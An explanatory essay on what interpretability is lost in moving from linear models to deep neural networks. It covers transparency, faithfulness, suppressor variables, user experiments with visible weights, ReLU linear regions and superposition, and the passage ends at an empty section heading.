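# Linear models and deep neural networks: what explainability is lost as accuracy and capability increase

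## What does it mean to be able to explain a model?

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to estimate an unknown one. A bank may use one to estimate an applicant's chance of default from their income and debts. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as any fixed function that produces a prediction from an input, given a set of parameters. Parameters are numbers inside the function, and setting them using past data is called training, or fitting. The input variables are called features, and a parameter that multiplies a feature is called a weight. Newton's law of gravitation and a neural network are both models under this definition, and Gambhir and colleagues hold that they differ in size and form but not in kind.

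In the 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether anyone could predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. The statistician Leo Breiman worked on the project and recalls it in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman 2001). The features were more than 450 weather readings, and the target was the next day's ozone. The analysts had seven years of records and used the first five as a training set, to estimate the weights, and the last two as a test set. A model with many parameters can fit chance patterns in its training data, so its training accuracy can overstate how well it predicts new cases. Test accuracy, the accuracy on cases not used in training, is a fairer measure. For yes-or-no targets, it is the share of cases the model gets right; for quantities, analysts usually average the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The project used large linear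 regressions and failed because the final model raised too many false alarms.

### Two formulas

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features, b₁ to bₙ are the weights, b₀ is the constant and ŷ is the prediction. For example, a model with invented numbers might predict ozone as 20 + 3 × temperature − 4 × wind speed. Each additional degree adds 3 to the forecast, whatever the wind speed. For a yes-or-no target, logistic regression passes the same kind of sum through a fixed S-shaped curve that converts it to a probability between 0 and 1.

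A deep neural network passes the features through several layers. Each hidden layer computes many weighted sums at once and then applies a non-linear function to every one of them, for instance a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With two hidden layers and a final sum, the formula is:

ŷ = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + c₁) + c₂) + c₃

The x now stands for the whole list of features, each W for a table of weights, each c for a list of constants and σ for the non-linear function. Deeper networks nest more layers in the same way. This formula is hardly longer than the linear one, but its symbols stand for far more numbers. With 450 features, a linear model has 451 parameters, while a network with two hidden layers of 100 sums each has 55,301 and is still very small by present standards.

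*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of black box: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps private. A linear model can be a black box of the second kind until its owner publishes it, but a deep network remains too complicated to comprehend even after its weights are published.

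### Transparency, and explanation after the fact

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that researchers called models "interpretable" without agreeing on what the word meant. It divided transparency, the kind of interpretability in which a person understands how the model itself works, into three properties.

Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A person with a pencil can do this for the invented ozone formula. Doing it for a linear model with 450 features is much harder, which is one reason Lipton denies that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. What counts as "reasonable" time is a matter of judgement, though he notes that human capacity is limited enough to keep the vagueness within a few orders of magnitude. With a decision tree,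 which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, a person may be able to follow a single prediction without being able to hold the whole model in mind, because the tree may contain thousands of questions but apply only a dozen to any one case.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive description. Lipton's example is a node in a decision tree that represents all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Decomposability depends on the features as much as on the formula, so a linear model built on anonymous or heavily processed features is not decomposable.

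Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear regression, training provably finds a single best set of weights, so long as no feature is an exact combination of the others. Deep learning has no comparable guarantee. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three features, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions. Their test errors were about equal, but each gave a different picture of the data.

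Lipton remarks that people have none of these properties, yet they explain themselves all the time. A doctor who calls a tumour malignant because it looks like earlier malignant ones has given a reason without describing any process in the brain. When explanations of this type concern a model, they are called post-hoc, because a separate method produces them after training. They may take the form of a sentence, a picture with the influential regions marked or a list of similar past cases. Engineers can add them without changing an accurate model, but nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the model's calculation.

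### One prediction or the whole model

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as a decision to refuse a loan. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all inputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), asked for both reasons for individual decisions and an understanding of a system's overall strengths and weaknesses.

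In a linear model, the global explanation also gives the local one. The weight of 3 on temperature applies to every day on record, so temperature's contribution to Tuesday's forecast is 3 times Tuesday's temperature. This is not true of deep networks. A saliency map, a common local explanation for image classifiers, marks the pixels whose change would most affect the output, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can yield a very different map. Even a thousand such maps are not a global explanation unless someone shows that the pattern also holds for the images that were not mapped.

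Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to the person who receives it. An explanation of any scope can be plausible without being faithful. Lipton discusses a system in which one model learned to choose actions and another was trained on human players' explanations to describe the strategy in words. Because the second model was rewarded for producing explanations that resembled the players', it could have given sensible commentary on a strategy that the first model was not following.

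A simple model can closely match another model's outputs without using the same inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the fitted model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in model that uses race could reproduce the scores of a tool that never does. She argues that ProPublica's method could not determine whether COMPAS uses race, but does not claim to know that it ignores race.

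Rudin also argues more broadly that every such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model. This is convincing against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but less convincing against true statements about part of it. For example, Rudin reports that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime. That statement leaves out nearly everything about the tool, but if correct, it is perfectly faithful, and a judge would want to know it.

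In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha hold that researchers must judge explanations by experiments that measure users' satisfaction, task performance, appropriate trust and mental model of the system. Satisfaction is close to a measure of plausibility. Asking users to predict what the system will do next is a harder test, but an unfaithful stand-in like the one in Rudin's example could also pass it, because it matches the system's outputs for the wrong reasons.

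### Where the trade-off comes from

The belief that more accurate models are less explainable comes in large part from Breiman's 2001 paper, which divided statistical modelling into two cultures. Statisticians in the data-modelling culture assume that some formula, often a linear one, generated the data, and they estimate its parameters. Those in the algorithmic culture treat the process that generated the data as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts. Breiman said that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he wrote the paper to persuade them to leave it. He argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction, and he called this the Occam dilemma.

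His evidence was mostly about trees. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which combine the votes of many randomly varied trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The forest had a lower test error than the single tree on all ten data sets, but the margin varied widely: 3.4% against 12.4% for recognising letters, 2.9% against 5.9% for breast cancer, and 24.2% against 25.3% for diabetes. He also claimed that linear regression usually predicts less well than neural networks, but gave no figures for this in the same passage. The closest he comes to testing a linear model is later in the paper, where logistic regression erred in 17.4% of cases on records of 155 hepatitis patients and a random forest erred in 12.3%. Predicting that every patient would survive would have given an error of 20.6%.

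Breiman advised analysts to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works, rather than choose between prediction and insight. He reasoned that a model that predicts poorly is a poor guide to the process behind the data. Some years later, this approach became known as post-hoc explanation.

Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at Fair Isaac, doubted from the start that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He replied to Breiman that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman considered this an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, retells the exchange and sides with Hoadley. She argues that Breiman saw a trade-off because he took "simple" to mean linear models and the trees that a 1984 algorithm could find. She also argues that where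 many different models predict about equally well, some are likely to be readable.

A chart from DARPA made the idea famous. DARPA's 2016 announcement described "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. A day later, Gunning (2016) charted this tension in a slide presentation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The chart plots families of methods, with accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal. Deep learning is at the accurate, opaque end, and decision trees are at the other. The chart includes a label for "statistical models" but doesn't name linear or logistic regression.

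Rudin objects that the chart's axes have no units and that no data lie behind it, although it looks like the result of running every method on one data set. She doubts that such an experiment would be fair if it compared a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She also objects to using a fixed data set, because analysts who can read a model use it to find mistakes in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data, and the larger gains came from interpreting results and correcting the records.

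Gunning marked the explainability axis of DARPA's chart "notional", and Gunning and Aha later called the whole figure notional. But they used it to illustrate a claim about real methods, and that claim needs evidence the figure doesn't provide. Anyone measuring explainability for the chart would also have to decide what the axis stands for. A long list of meaningful questions is decomposable but hard to simulate, so its position would depend on which of those properties the analyst scored.

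### Accuracy and capability

The vertical axis is ambiguous as well. Gunning labelled it prediction accuracy, and Gunning and Aha changed the label to "learning performance" in the version they published. That phrase can refer to accuracy, meaning how low the error is on a fixed task, or to capability, meaning the range of tasks a system can do at all. Gambhir and colleagues come near this distinction when they weigh interpretability against expressivity, roughly the variety of functions a model can represent, rather than against the error rate on any one problem.

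On the hepatitis records the forest and the linear formula did the same job, so a hospital could choose the formula, which its doctors can read, and accept about five more errors per hundred patients. As early as 2001, Breiman listed speech, image and handwriting recognition among the problems to which the usual statistical models obviously did not apply. Rudin, who rejects the trade-off between accuracy and explainability for noisy outcomes such as re-arrest or equipment failure, agrees that very complex networks now dominate vision and language. Lipton noted that some arguments against opaque models would rule out any system able to match people at complex tasks. Unlike the hospital, a court reporter who turns down a speech network has no linear model to use instead and has to type the transcript.

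## What can be read from a linear model, and when does the reading mislead?

Suppose an estate agent fits a linear model to past sales, using each flat's size in square metres and its age in years:

price in thousands = 50 + 2 × size − 1.5 × age

For an 80 m² flat that is 20 years old, the formula gives 50 + 160 − 30 = 180, or a price of 180,000. The example is fictional, but a reader can work through any linear model in the same way.

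### What the formula gives exactly

Ten extra square metres add 20 to the prediction, and ten extra years subtract 15. This is true of every flat, so there is no need to test the model on thousands of flats to check whether it ever penalises extra space.

The formula also explains the whole gap between two predictions. The average flat in the agent's records is 70 m² and 30 years old, and the model puts it at 145, which is 35 less than our flat. Our flat is 10 m² larger, which adds 2 × 10 = 20, and 10 years newer, which adds 1.5 × 10 = 15. These add up to exactly 35 because the effects of size and age don't depend on each other. Shapley values, a method for dividing up the predictions of more complicated models, give the same split for a linear model with independent features. The split depends on the comparison, though. The model puts a newly built flat of 80 m² at 210, so our flat is 30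 cheaper than that one, all because of age.

An owner can also work out the smallest change that would reverse a decision. Suppose a bank lends only on flats that the model values at 200 or more, and our flat is 20 short. Making it 10 m² larger or 13⅓ years newer would close the gap. If both features can change, and one square metre counts as a step of the same size as one year, the smallest change alters each feature in proportion to its weight, making the flat 6.4 m² larger and 4.8 years newer. The distance is 8, which is the shortfall of 20 divided by √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5.

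Logistic regression keeps these properties on a different scale. Its weighted sum is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Adding 1 to a feature with weight b therefore multiplies the odds by e^b, called the odds ratio. Suppose a logistic regression estimates the chance that a flat sells within a month, and having a balcony has a weight of 0.69. Since e^0.69 is about 2, a balcony doubles the odds for every flat, but it doesn't double the probability. A 10% chance of selling rises to about 18%, and a 50% chance rises to about 67%.

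Analysts can also calculate a standard error for each weight, which estimates how much the weight would vary if the agent had recorded a different sample of sales. With a standard error of 0.2, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the weight on size runs from 1.6 to 2.4. This interval is less secure than the arithmetic above because the usual calculation assumes that price rises in a straight line with size, and that the errors on different sales are independent and similar in spread. Even if these assumptions hold, a narrow interval shows only that the weight is estimated precisely, and the reader may still misinterpret what it means.

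### A large weight on an irrelevant feature

Readers often take a large weight as a sign that the feature is related to the target. This can be wrong even when the model predicts perfectly. A simple example, adapted from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), has two features. Let s be the target and d an unrelated disturbance, both with mean 0 and variance 1. One instrument records x₁ = s + d, and another records x₂ = d, which contains no information about s.

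A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)d. Because s and d are independent, the average squared difference between this prediction and s is:

(1 − w₁)² + (w₁ + w₂)²

With x₂ alone, the best weight is 0 and the error is 1, no better than always guessing the average. With x₁ alone, the best weight is ½ and the error is ½. With both features, the weights 1 and −1 reduce the error to 0, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The irrelevant feature gets a weight as large in magnitude as the relevant one because subtracting it removes the disturbance from x₁.

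Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022) give a hypothetical clinical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model given a patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and so diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees the large weight on sex may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease, or even helps cause it. The researchers argue that such cases refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret, but this goes too far, because the clinician can still tell from the model that it uses sex and exactly how.

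Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed a correction for readers who want to know about the data. It multiplies the weights by the features' covariance matrix, a table showing how much each feature varies and how much each pair varies together. In the example, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The calculation is:

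for x₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

for x₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The result, (1, 0), is the activation pattern. Each entry is the covariance between one feature and the model's output, so the suppressor's entry is 0.

The pattern can't replace the weights, however. An analyst who deleted x₂ because its pattern value was zero would raise the error from 0 to at least ½. The pattern value can also be nonzero for a feature that the model doesn't use. If the estate agent's model used only size, the number of rooms would still have a positive pattern value, because larger flats tend to have more rooms. A bank that wanted to know whether the model used the number of rooms would have to look at the weights.

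A suppressor misleads less when it records the disturbance less cleanly. If x₂ also contains independent noise of variance 1, the best weights in the example become ⅔ and −⅓. The suppressor still has a weight, but a reader is less likely to mistake it for the main feature. Forcing most weights to zero to get a shorter formula doesn't reliably remove suppressors, because the model may need them to predict well. The problem extends beyond linear models, since most of the attribution methods that Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues analysed can also assign importance to suppressors.

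### Correlated features

Suppressors are an extreme case of something that happens whenever features are correlated. Training chooses all the weights together, so the weight on one feature depends on which others are in the model. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, set out the formula for two features. If every variable has been rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the weight on the first feature is:

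b₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two features with the target, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Swapping r₁ and r₂ gives the weight on the second feature. When r₁₂ is zero, each weight equals that feature's correlation with the target. The table shows Nickerson and Brown's results when r₁ is 0.44 and r₁₂ is 0.60.

| Correlation of x₂ with the target | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ |
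|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.26 |
| 0.00 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.73 |

In the row for 0.10, x₂ rises with the target but has a negative weight. The sign reverses whenever the correlation between the features exceeds r₂ / r₁, which here is 0.10 / 0.44, or about 0.23.

A reversed sign can be correct, because a weight measures the difference in prediction between cases that differ in one feature and match on all the others. Flats with more rooms usually cost more, but if two flats have the same floor area, the one with more rooms has smaller rooms, and buyers may pay less for it. The weight on rooms can therefore be negative in a model that includes floor area.

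Correlation also makes the weights less certain. With two features, it multiplies their standard errors by 1/√(1 − r₁₂²), which is 1.25 at a correlation of 0.60 and about 3.2 at 0.95. In the extreme case, if an agent recorded the same floor area in two columns, weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 would give identical predictions, and the data would provide no basis for choosing among them. The predictions would be as good as before, but the split of weight between the columns would be arbitrary.

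*Interpreting weights of multimodal machine learning models* (Winter, Goltermann and colleagues, 2021) criticises a published study for making these mistakes. In that study, Price and colleagues trained a model to distinguish young adults who had suffered childhood maltreatment from those who hadn't, using features that included brain measurements, socioeconomic status, mental health, age and scanning site. They concluded from the weights that particular brain regions differed between the two groups. Winter and colleagues object that a brain region could have a large weight only because it corrected errors in other features, and that mental health and socioeconomic status probably produced most of the accuracy. They suggest training a model on the brain measurements alone, because its accuracy would show directly whether those measurements carry information about maltreatment, which the weights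 in the full model can't show.

### Weights and causes

Suppose the owner of our flat reads the weight of 2 on size and considers a 10 m² extension. The model's prediction will go up by 20, but the market price may not. Larger flats in the agent's records might also be in better streets, in which case the weight on size would include part of the value of the street. The owner wants to know how the extension would change the price of one flat, but the weight describes how prices differ between existing flats.

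Leaving a feature out of a linear model can reverse the conclusion, as in a medical case that Nickerson and Brown discuss. Charig and colleagues compared 350 open operations for kidney stones with 350 operations using a less invasive method. The less invasive method succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. However, open surgery did better on both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). Large stones, which are harder to treat, accounted for 263 of the open operations but only 80 of the less invasive ones. A linear model whose only feature was the type of operation would favour the less invasive method, but with stone size added, it would favour open surgery.

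Both models would correctly summarise the records they used. A patient choosing an operation should prefer the model that includes stone size, because the stone had its size before anyone chose the operation. That reason comes from knowing how the hospital works and could not be calculated from the weights. The surgeons may also have considered other, unrecorded differences between patients. In a similar example from Lipton, the weight on flu vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

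People who know a linear model's weights can sometimes change their scores without changing the outcome the model is meant to predict. Lipton reports that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. An applicant who knows that a lower debt ratio raises the score can ask for a higher credit limit and keep spending the same amount. This raises the score, as the formula implies, but leaves the applicant no more able to repay a loan. If enough people do this, the debt ratio will predict default less well than it did in the training data.

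### Too many features, or features without names

A linear model of product reviews might have one weight for each of 50,000 words. A computer could split any prediction exactly into the words' contributions and list the largest, but the list might be a poor summary. If the top ten words contribute 5 points in total and 1,000 others contribute 0.01 each, the words left off the list contribute twice as much as those on it. Training is also less transparent when there are more features than records, because infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data equally well. The analyst then has to add a rule for choosing among them, such as a penalty on large weights.

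Features with no plain meaning cause a different problem. Analysts often build new features from the original ones to make a linear model more accurate. For example, the estate agent might add the square of the size, so that the size part of the formula becomes 3 × size − 0.01 × size². The model is still linear in its features, but nobody can change a flat's size while keeping its square fixed, so neither weight alone gives the effect of an extra square metre. That effect is now about 2 for a 50 m² flat and about 1 for a 100 m² flat. A reader can work this out for one squared term. With hundreds of ratios, averages and products, the weights are still exact, but they apply to quantities that have no plain meaning.

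Lipton argues that a linear model often needs such features to match the accuracy of a deep network, which can work from raw or lightly processed data. He cites his own work on hospital patients' measurements over time, where linear models needed these features to come close to a recurrent neural network, which reads a series one step at a time. So an analyst may have to choose between a simple formula whose inputs are hard to interpret and a network that uses familiar inputs in a way that is hard to interpret.

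Even so, familiar inputs don't make the network transparent. A doctor who knows that an input is a patient's heart rate knows what went into the network, but not what the network did with it. The choice is unnecessary when a short list of ordinary features predicts about as well as anything else.

### What people do with visible weights

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) tested whether people use a linear model better when they can see its weights. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online in the US, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression that explained 82% of the variance in prices.

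Some participants saw a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some saw the weights and others saw only which features the model used. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat. The researchers chose flats for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, except for one of the unusual flats described below. Any difference in behaviour on the matched flats therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

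In the first experiment, 1,250 people each valued 12 flats, ten ordinary and two unusual. For each flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. A comparison group worked without a model. People who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions best, while people who saw eight did worst, even worse than people who saw none. The average errors of these two groups differed by $129,000, for flats with an average price of $1.2 million. Lipton's argument about simulatability concerned models with very many features, but eight were already too many for these participants.

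Being able to predict the model's output didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary flats, the researchers found no significant difference in how closely people followed a model with two visible weights and one with eight features and hidden workings. Participants with a model did better than those without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

The experiment included two unusual flats to test whether people could catch the model's mistakes. One, which was invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet (67 m²). The model added $350,000 per bathroom and predicted a price of $1.5 million, which the researchers were confident was too high. People who saw the model's two weights gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. Overall, people who could see weights corrected the model less than people who couldn't. For the other unusual flat,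 a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who could see weights also gave estimates further from the actual sale price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

The researchers suggest two reasons. People who couldn't see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price. Their guess stayed on the screen while they set their own price, and may have pulled it down. If so, they did better than the people who could see the weights because they misunderstood the model. The researchers also suspect that seeing the weights distracted people from the flat itself.

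The other two experiments gave some support to these explanations. When 1,000 people valued every flat before seeing any model, those who later saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. In the last experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model without first guessing its predictions. Visible weights again made them less likely to correct it, but the difference disappeared when a message warned them that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Distraction remains a plausible explanation, but the researchers didn't observe it directly because they didn't record how participants reasoned.

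The participants were all members of the public doing a short task, with little reason to study the model closely. Professionals who depend on a model might do better, though training alone may not be enough. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020) in which data scientists overtrusted and misused interpretability tools, one of which displayed models built to be readable.

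These results are about how people use the weights, which still describe the model accurately. Each extra bathroom added exactly $350,000 to the predicted price of any flat, however small. But that figure was a very poor estimate of what a third bathroom adds to the market price of a one-bedroom flat. An earlier version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* explains that the model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The researchers knew from the weights where the model would fail, and they designed the unusual flats accordingly.

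## What is lost when a model gains hidden layers?

The value of an extra bathroom depends on how many bedrooms a flat has, but the flat-price model could not account for this. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *Deep Feedforward Networks* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) calls the inability to represent interactions an obvious defect of linear models. An analyst can work around it by adding a combined feature, such as bathrooms per bedroom. A model with a hidden layer can learn such combinations during training, without anyone having to choose them or write down what they mean.

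### The smallest case

Many staircases have a light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom. In the simplest wiring, the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Let x₁ and x₂ be the positions of the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down, and let the target be 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. This function is called exclusive-or.

No linear model can compute the exclusive or of two switches, which is 1 when exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise. The output must be 0 when both switches are down, so the constant must be 0. It must be 1 when either switch is up alone, so both weights must be 1. But then the model predicts 2 when both are up, instead of 0. The linear model with the smallest average squared error across the four cases has two weights of 0 and a constant of 0.5, so it always predicts 0.5. Logistic regression can get at most three of the four cases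 right.

A network with two hidden units gets all four right:

f = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Here relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers also call hidden units neurons. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2020) trace this name to a simplified 1943 model of the human neuron.

| x₁ | x₂ | First unit | Second unit | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
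| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last step of the network is still a linear model, but its weights of 1 and −2 apply to the two hidden units, and it no longer has a weight on x₁. In a network this small, a reader can name the units. The first counts the switches that are up, and the second shows whether both are.

The reason is easier to see if the switches are replaced with dimmers that can take any value from 0 to 1. If the two values add up to less than 1, the second unit is 0 and f = x₁ + x₂. If they add up to more than 1, both units are active and f = 2 − x₁ − x₂. The effect of x₁ is therefore +1 in one half of the square of possible settings and −1 in the other. At (0.2, 0.3) and at (0.7, 0.8) the network gives the same output, 0.5, but raising x₁ slightly makes the light brighter in the first case and dimmer in the second. The average effect over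 the whole square is 0, although x₁ matters as much as the other input. A feature attribution still has to assign a single number to x₁, and different methods give different numbers.

### A patchwork of linear models

Larger networks built from ReLU units have the same structure. For any given input, each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its weighted sum unchanged. If the on-off pattern is fixed, every layer computes a weighted sum of weighted sums, which simplifies to a single weighted sum. Inputs that share a pattern form a region, and within that region the network is an ordinary linear model whose weights a computer can calculate exactly.

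A bank with a deep network could therefore give each applicant a true linear formula, but it would hold only within that applicant's region. For the flat that was 20 short of the bank's limit, one division gave the smallest change that would close the gap. With a network, that calculation is reliable only if the change stays within the region.

The number of regions can grow very fast with depth. Suppose both inputs of the staircase network have the same value x. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which makes two straight pieces. Feeding this output into a second copy of the network makes it rise and fall twice, in four pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers of two units each produce 1,024 pieces. A single hidden layer with the same 20 units can produce at most 21, because each unit adds only one bend. *When Deep Learning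 Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey of the mathematics, gives the general result that L layers of n units each can produce n^L pieces.

For networks with more than one feature, Montúfar and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound on the largest possible number of regions. With n₀ features and L hidden layers of n units each, where n is at least n₀, some choice of weights gives at least

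⌊n/n₀⌋^(n₀(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀)]

regions. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. With two features and five layers of ten units, this comes to 5⁸ × 56, or 21,875,000. One layer of 50 units can have no more than 1,276.

These figures describe what carefully chosen weights could do, but other weights would give the same network a single region. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that at the random weights from which training starts, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In their experiments, trained networks also stayed far below the exponential maximum. Depth doesn't always raise that maximum. In *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra and colleagues (2017) showed that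 a shallow network can have more regions than a deep one when features outnumber neurons, as they would in a network with 450 weather readings and 200 hidden units.

The number of regions is a poor measure of how much explainability is lost. A network with a million regions could be nearly linear, because neighbouring regions may have almost identical weights, whereas the staircase network reverses both its weights at a single boundary. The distance from an input to the nearest boundary bears more directly on explanation. Hanin and Rolnick also show that, at the starting weights, this distance shrinks on average in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, so with ten times as many neurons, an applicant's exact formula would hold over roughly a tenth of the distance.

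### Hidden units have no names

Even where a local formula is valid, it leaves out the steps between input and output. Researchers can inspect each of those steps. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, they know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, because each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but they don't know why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

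In a deep network, every layer after the first takes inputs with no plain meaning. Nobody has a list of what the hidden units stand for, as a bank does for the columns in its records. Linear models have part of this difficulty when their inputs are ratios and products of recorded variables.

The weights are also not unique. Swapping the two hidden units of the staircase network, along with their weights, does not change the output. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent orderings. Multiplying a relu unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the output unchanged, so the size of a single weight means little by itself.

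An analyst could allow for reorderings and changes of scale, because the units still do the same jobs. It is harder to allow for a network that does different jobs and reaches the same answers:

g = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

One unit of g detects that the first switch is up without the second, and the other detects the reverse. Neither unit counts switches. But f and g agree on all four positions of the switches, so a training set of those positions gives no basis for choosing between them. They differ only on other inputs. For example, with both dimmers at 0.5, f gives 1 and g gives 0. An analyst faces the same problem with Breiman's 32 solutions.

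### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers can try to work out what each hidden neuron represents by looking at which inputs activate it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which this would be easy, because one neuron would respond only to red, another to left-facing curves and another to dog snouts. Elhage and colleagues found some neurons that matched a single concept, but such neurons seemed rare in large language models.

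A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, sets two conditions for the term. The neuron must be strongly active for at least two distinct concepts, and changing its activity must affect the network's behaviour related to both. The second condition excludes a neuron that reacts to a concept if the network doesn't use that reaction.

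The most widely discussed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons to hold them. A made-up example shows how this is possible. Suppose a network has two neurons, n₁ and n₂, with which to record whether a text is in French, is about chess or is about cookery. It could use the pattern (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for chess and (1, 1) for cookery. Three units in the next layer could then recover the concepts:

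French = relu(n₁ − n₂)

chess = relu(n₂ − n₁)

cookery = relu(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

These formulas work when only one concept is present. But the first neuron is active for both French and cookery, so nobody could give it a sensible name by examining it alone. A French text about chess also produces (1, 1), so the network classifies it as a recipe. If such texts are rare, the occasional mistake may do less harm than leaving out one of the concepts. A layer with thousands of neurons can give each concept a pattern that barely overlaps with any other, so each confusion is slight.

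If superposition is the cause, the meanings are still in the network, as combinations of neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to extract many interpretable features, each a combination of neurons, from a small language model. Barez and colleagues nevertheless say that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They point out that such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, and that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every concept.

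Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) also caution in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers have mostly studied superposition in idealised settings, where concepts are rarely present and occur independently of each other, whereas real concepts often occur together. If half of all chess texts were in French, the two-neuron scheme would work badly, and training would tend to favour a different one.

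Individual neurons may also be easier to interpret than the early findings suggested. Barez and colleagues cite recent work which found that the layers with the most neurons in language models hold more interpretable representations. They add that some of the concepts a network uses may have no natural description in human terms. An analyst could then isolate such a concept and still have no name for it.

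### How hard it is to answer a question about a model

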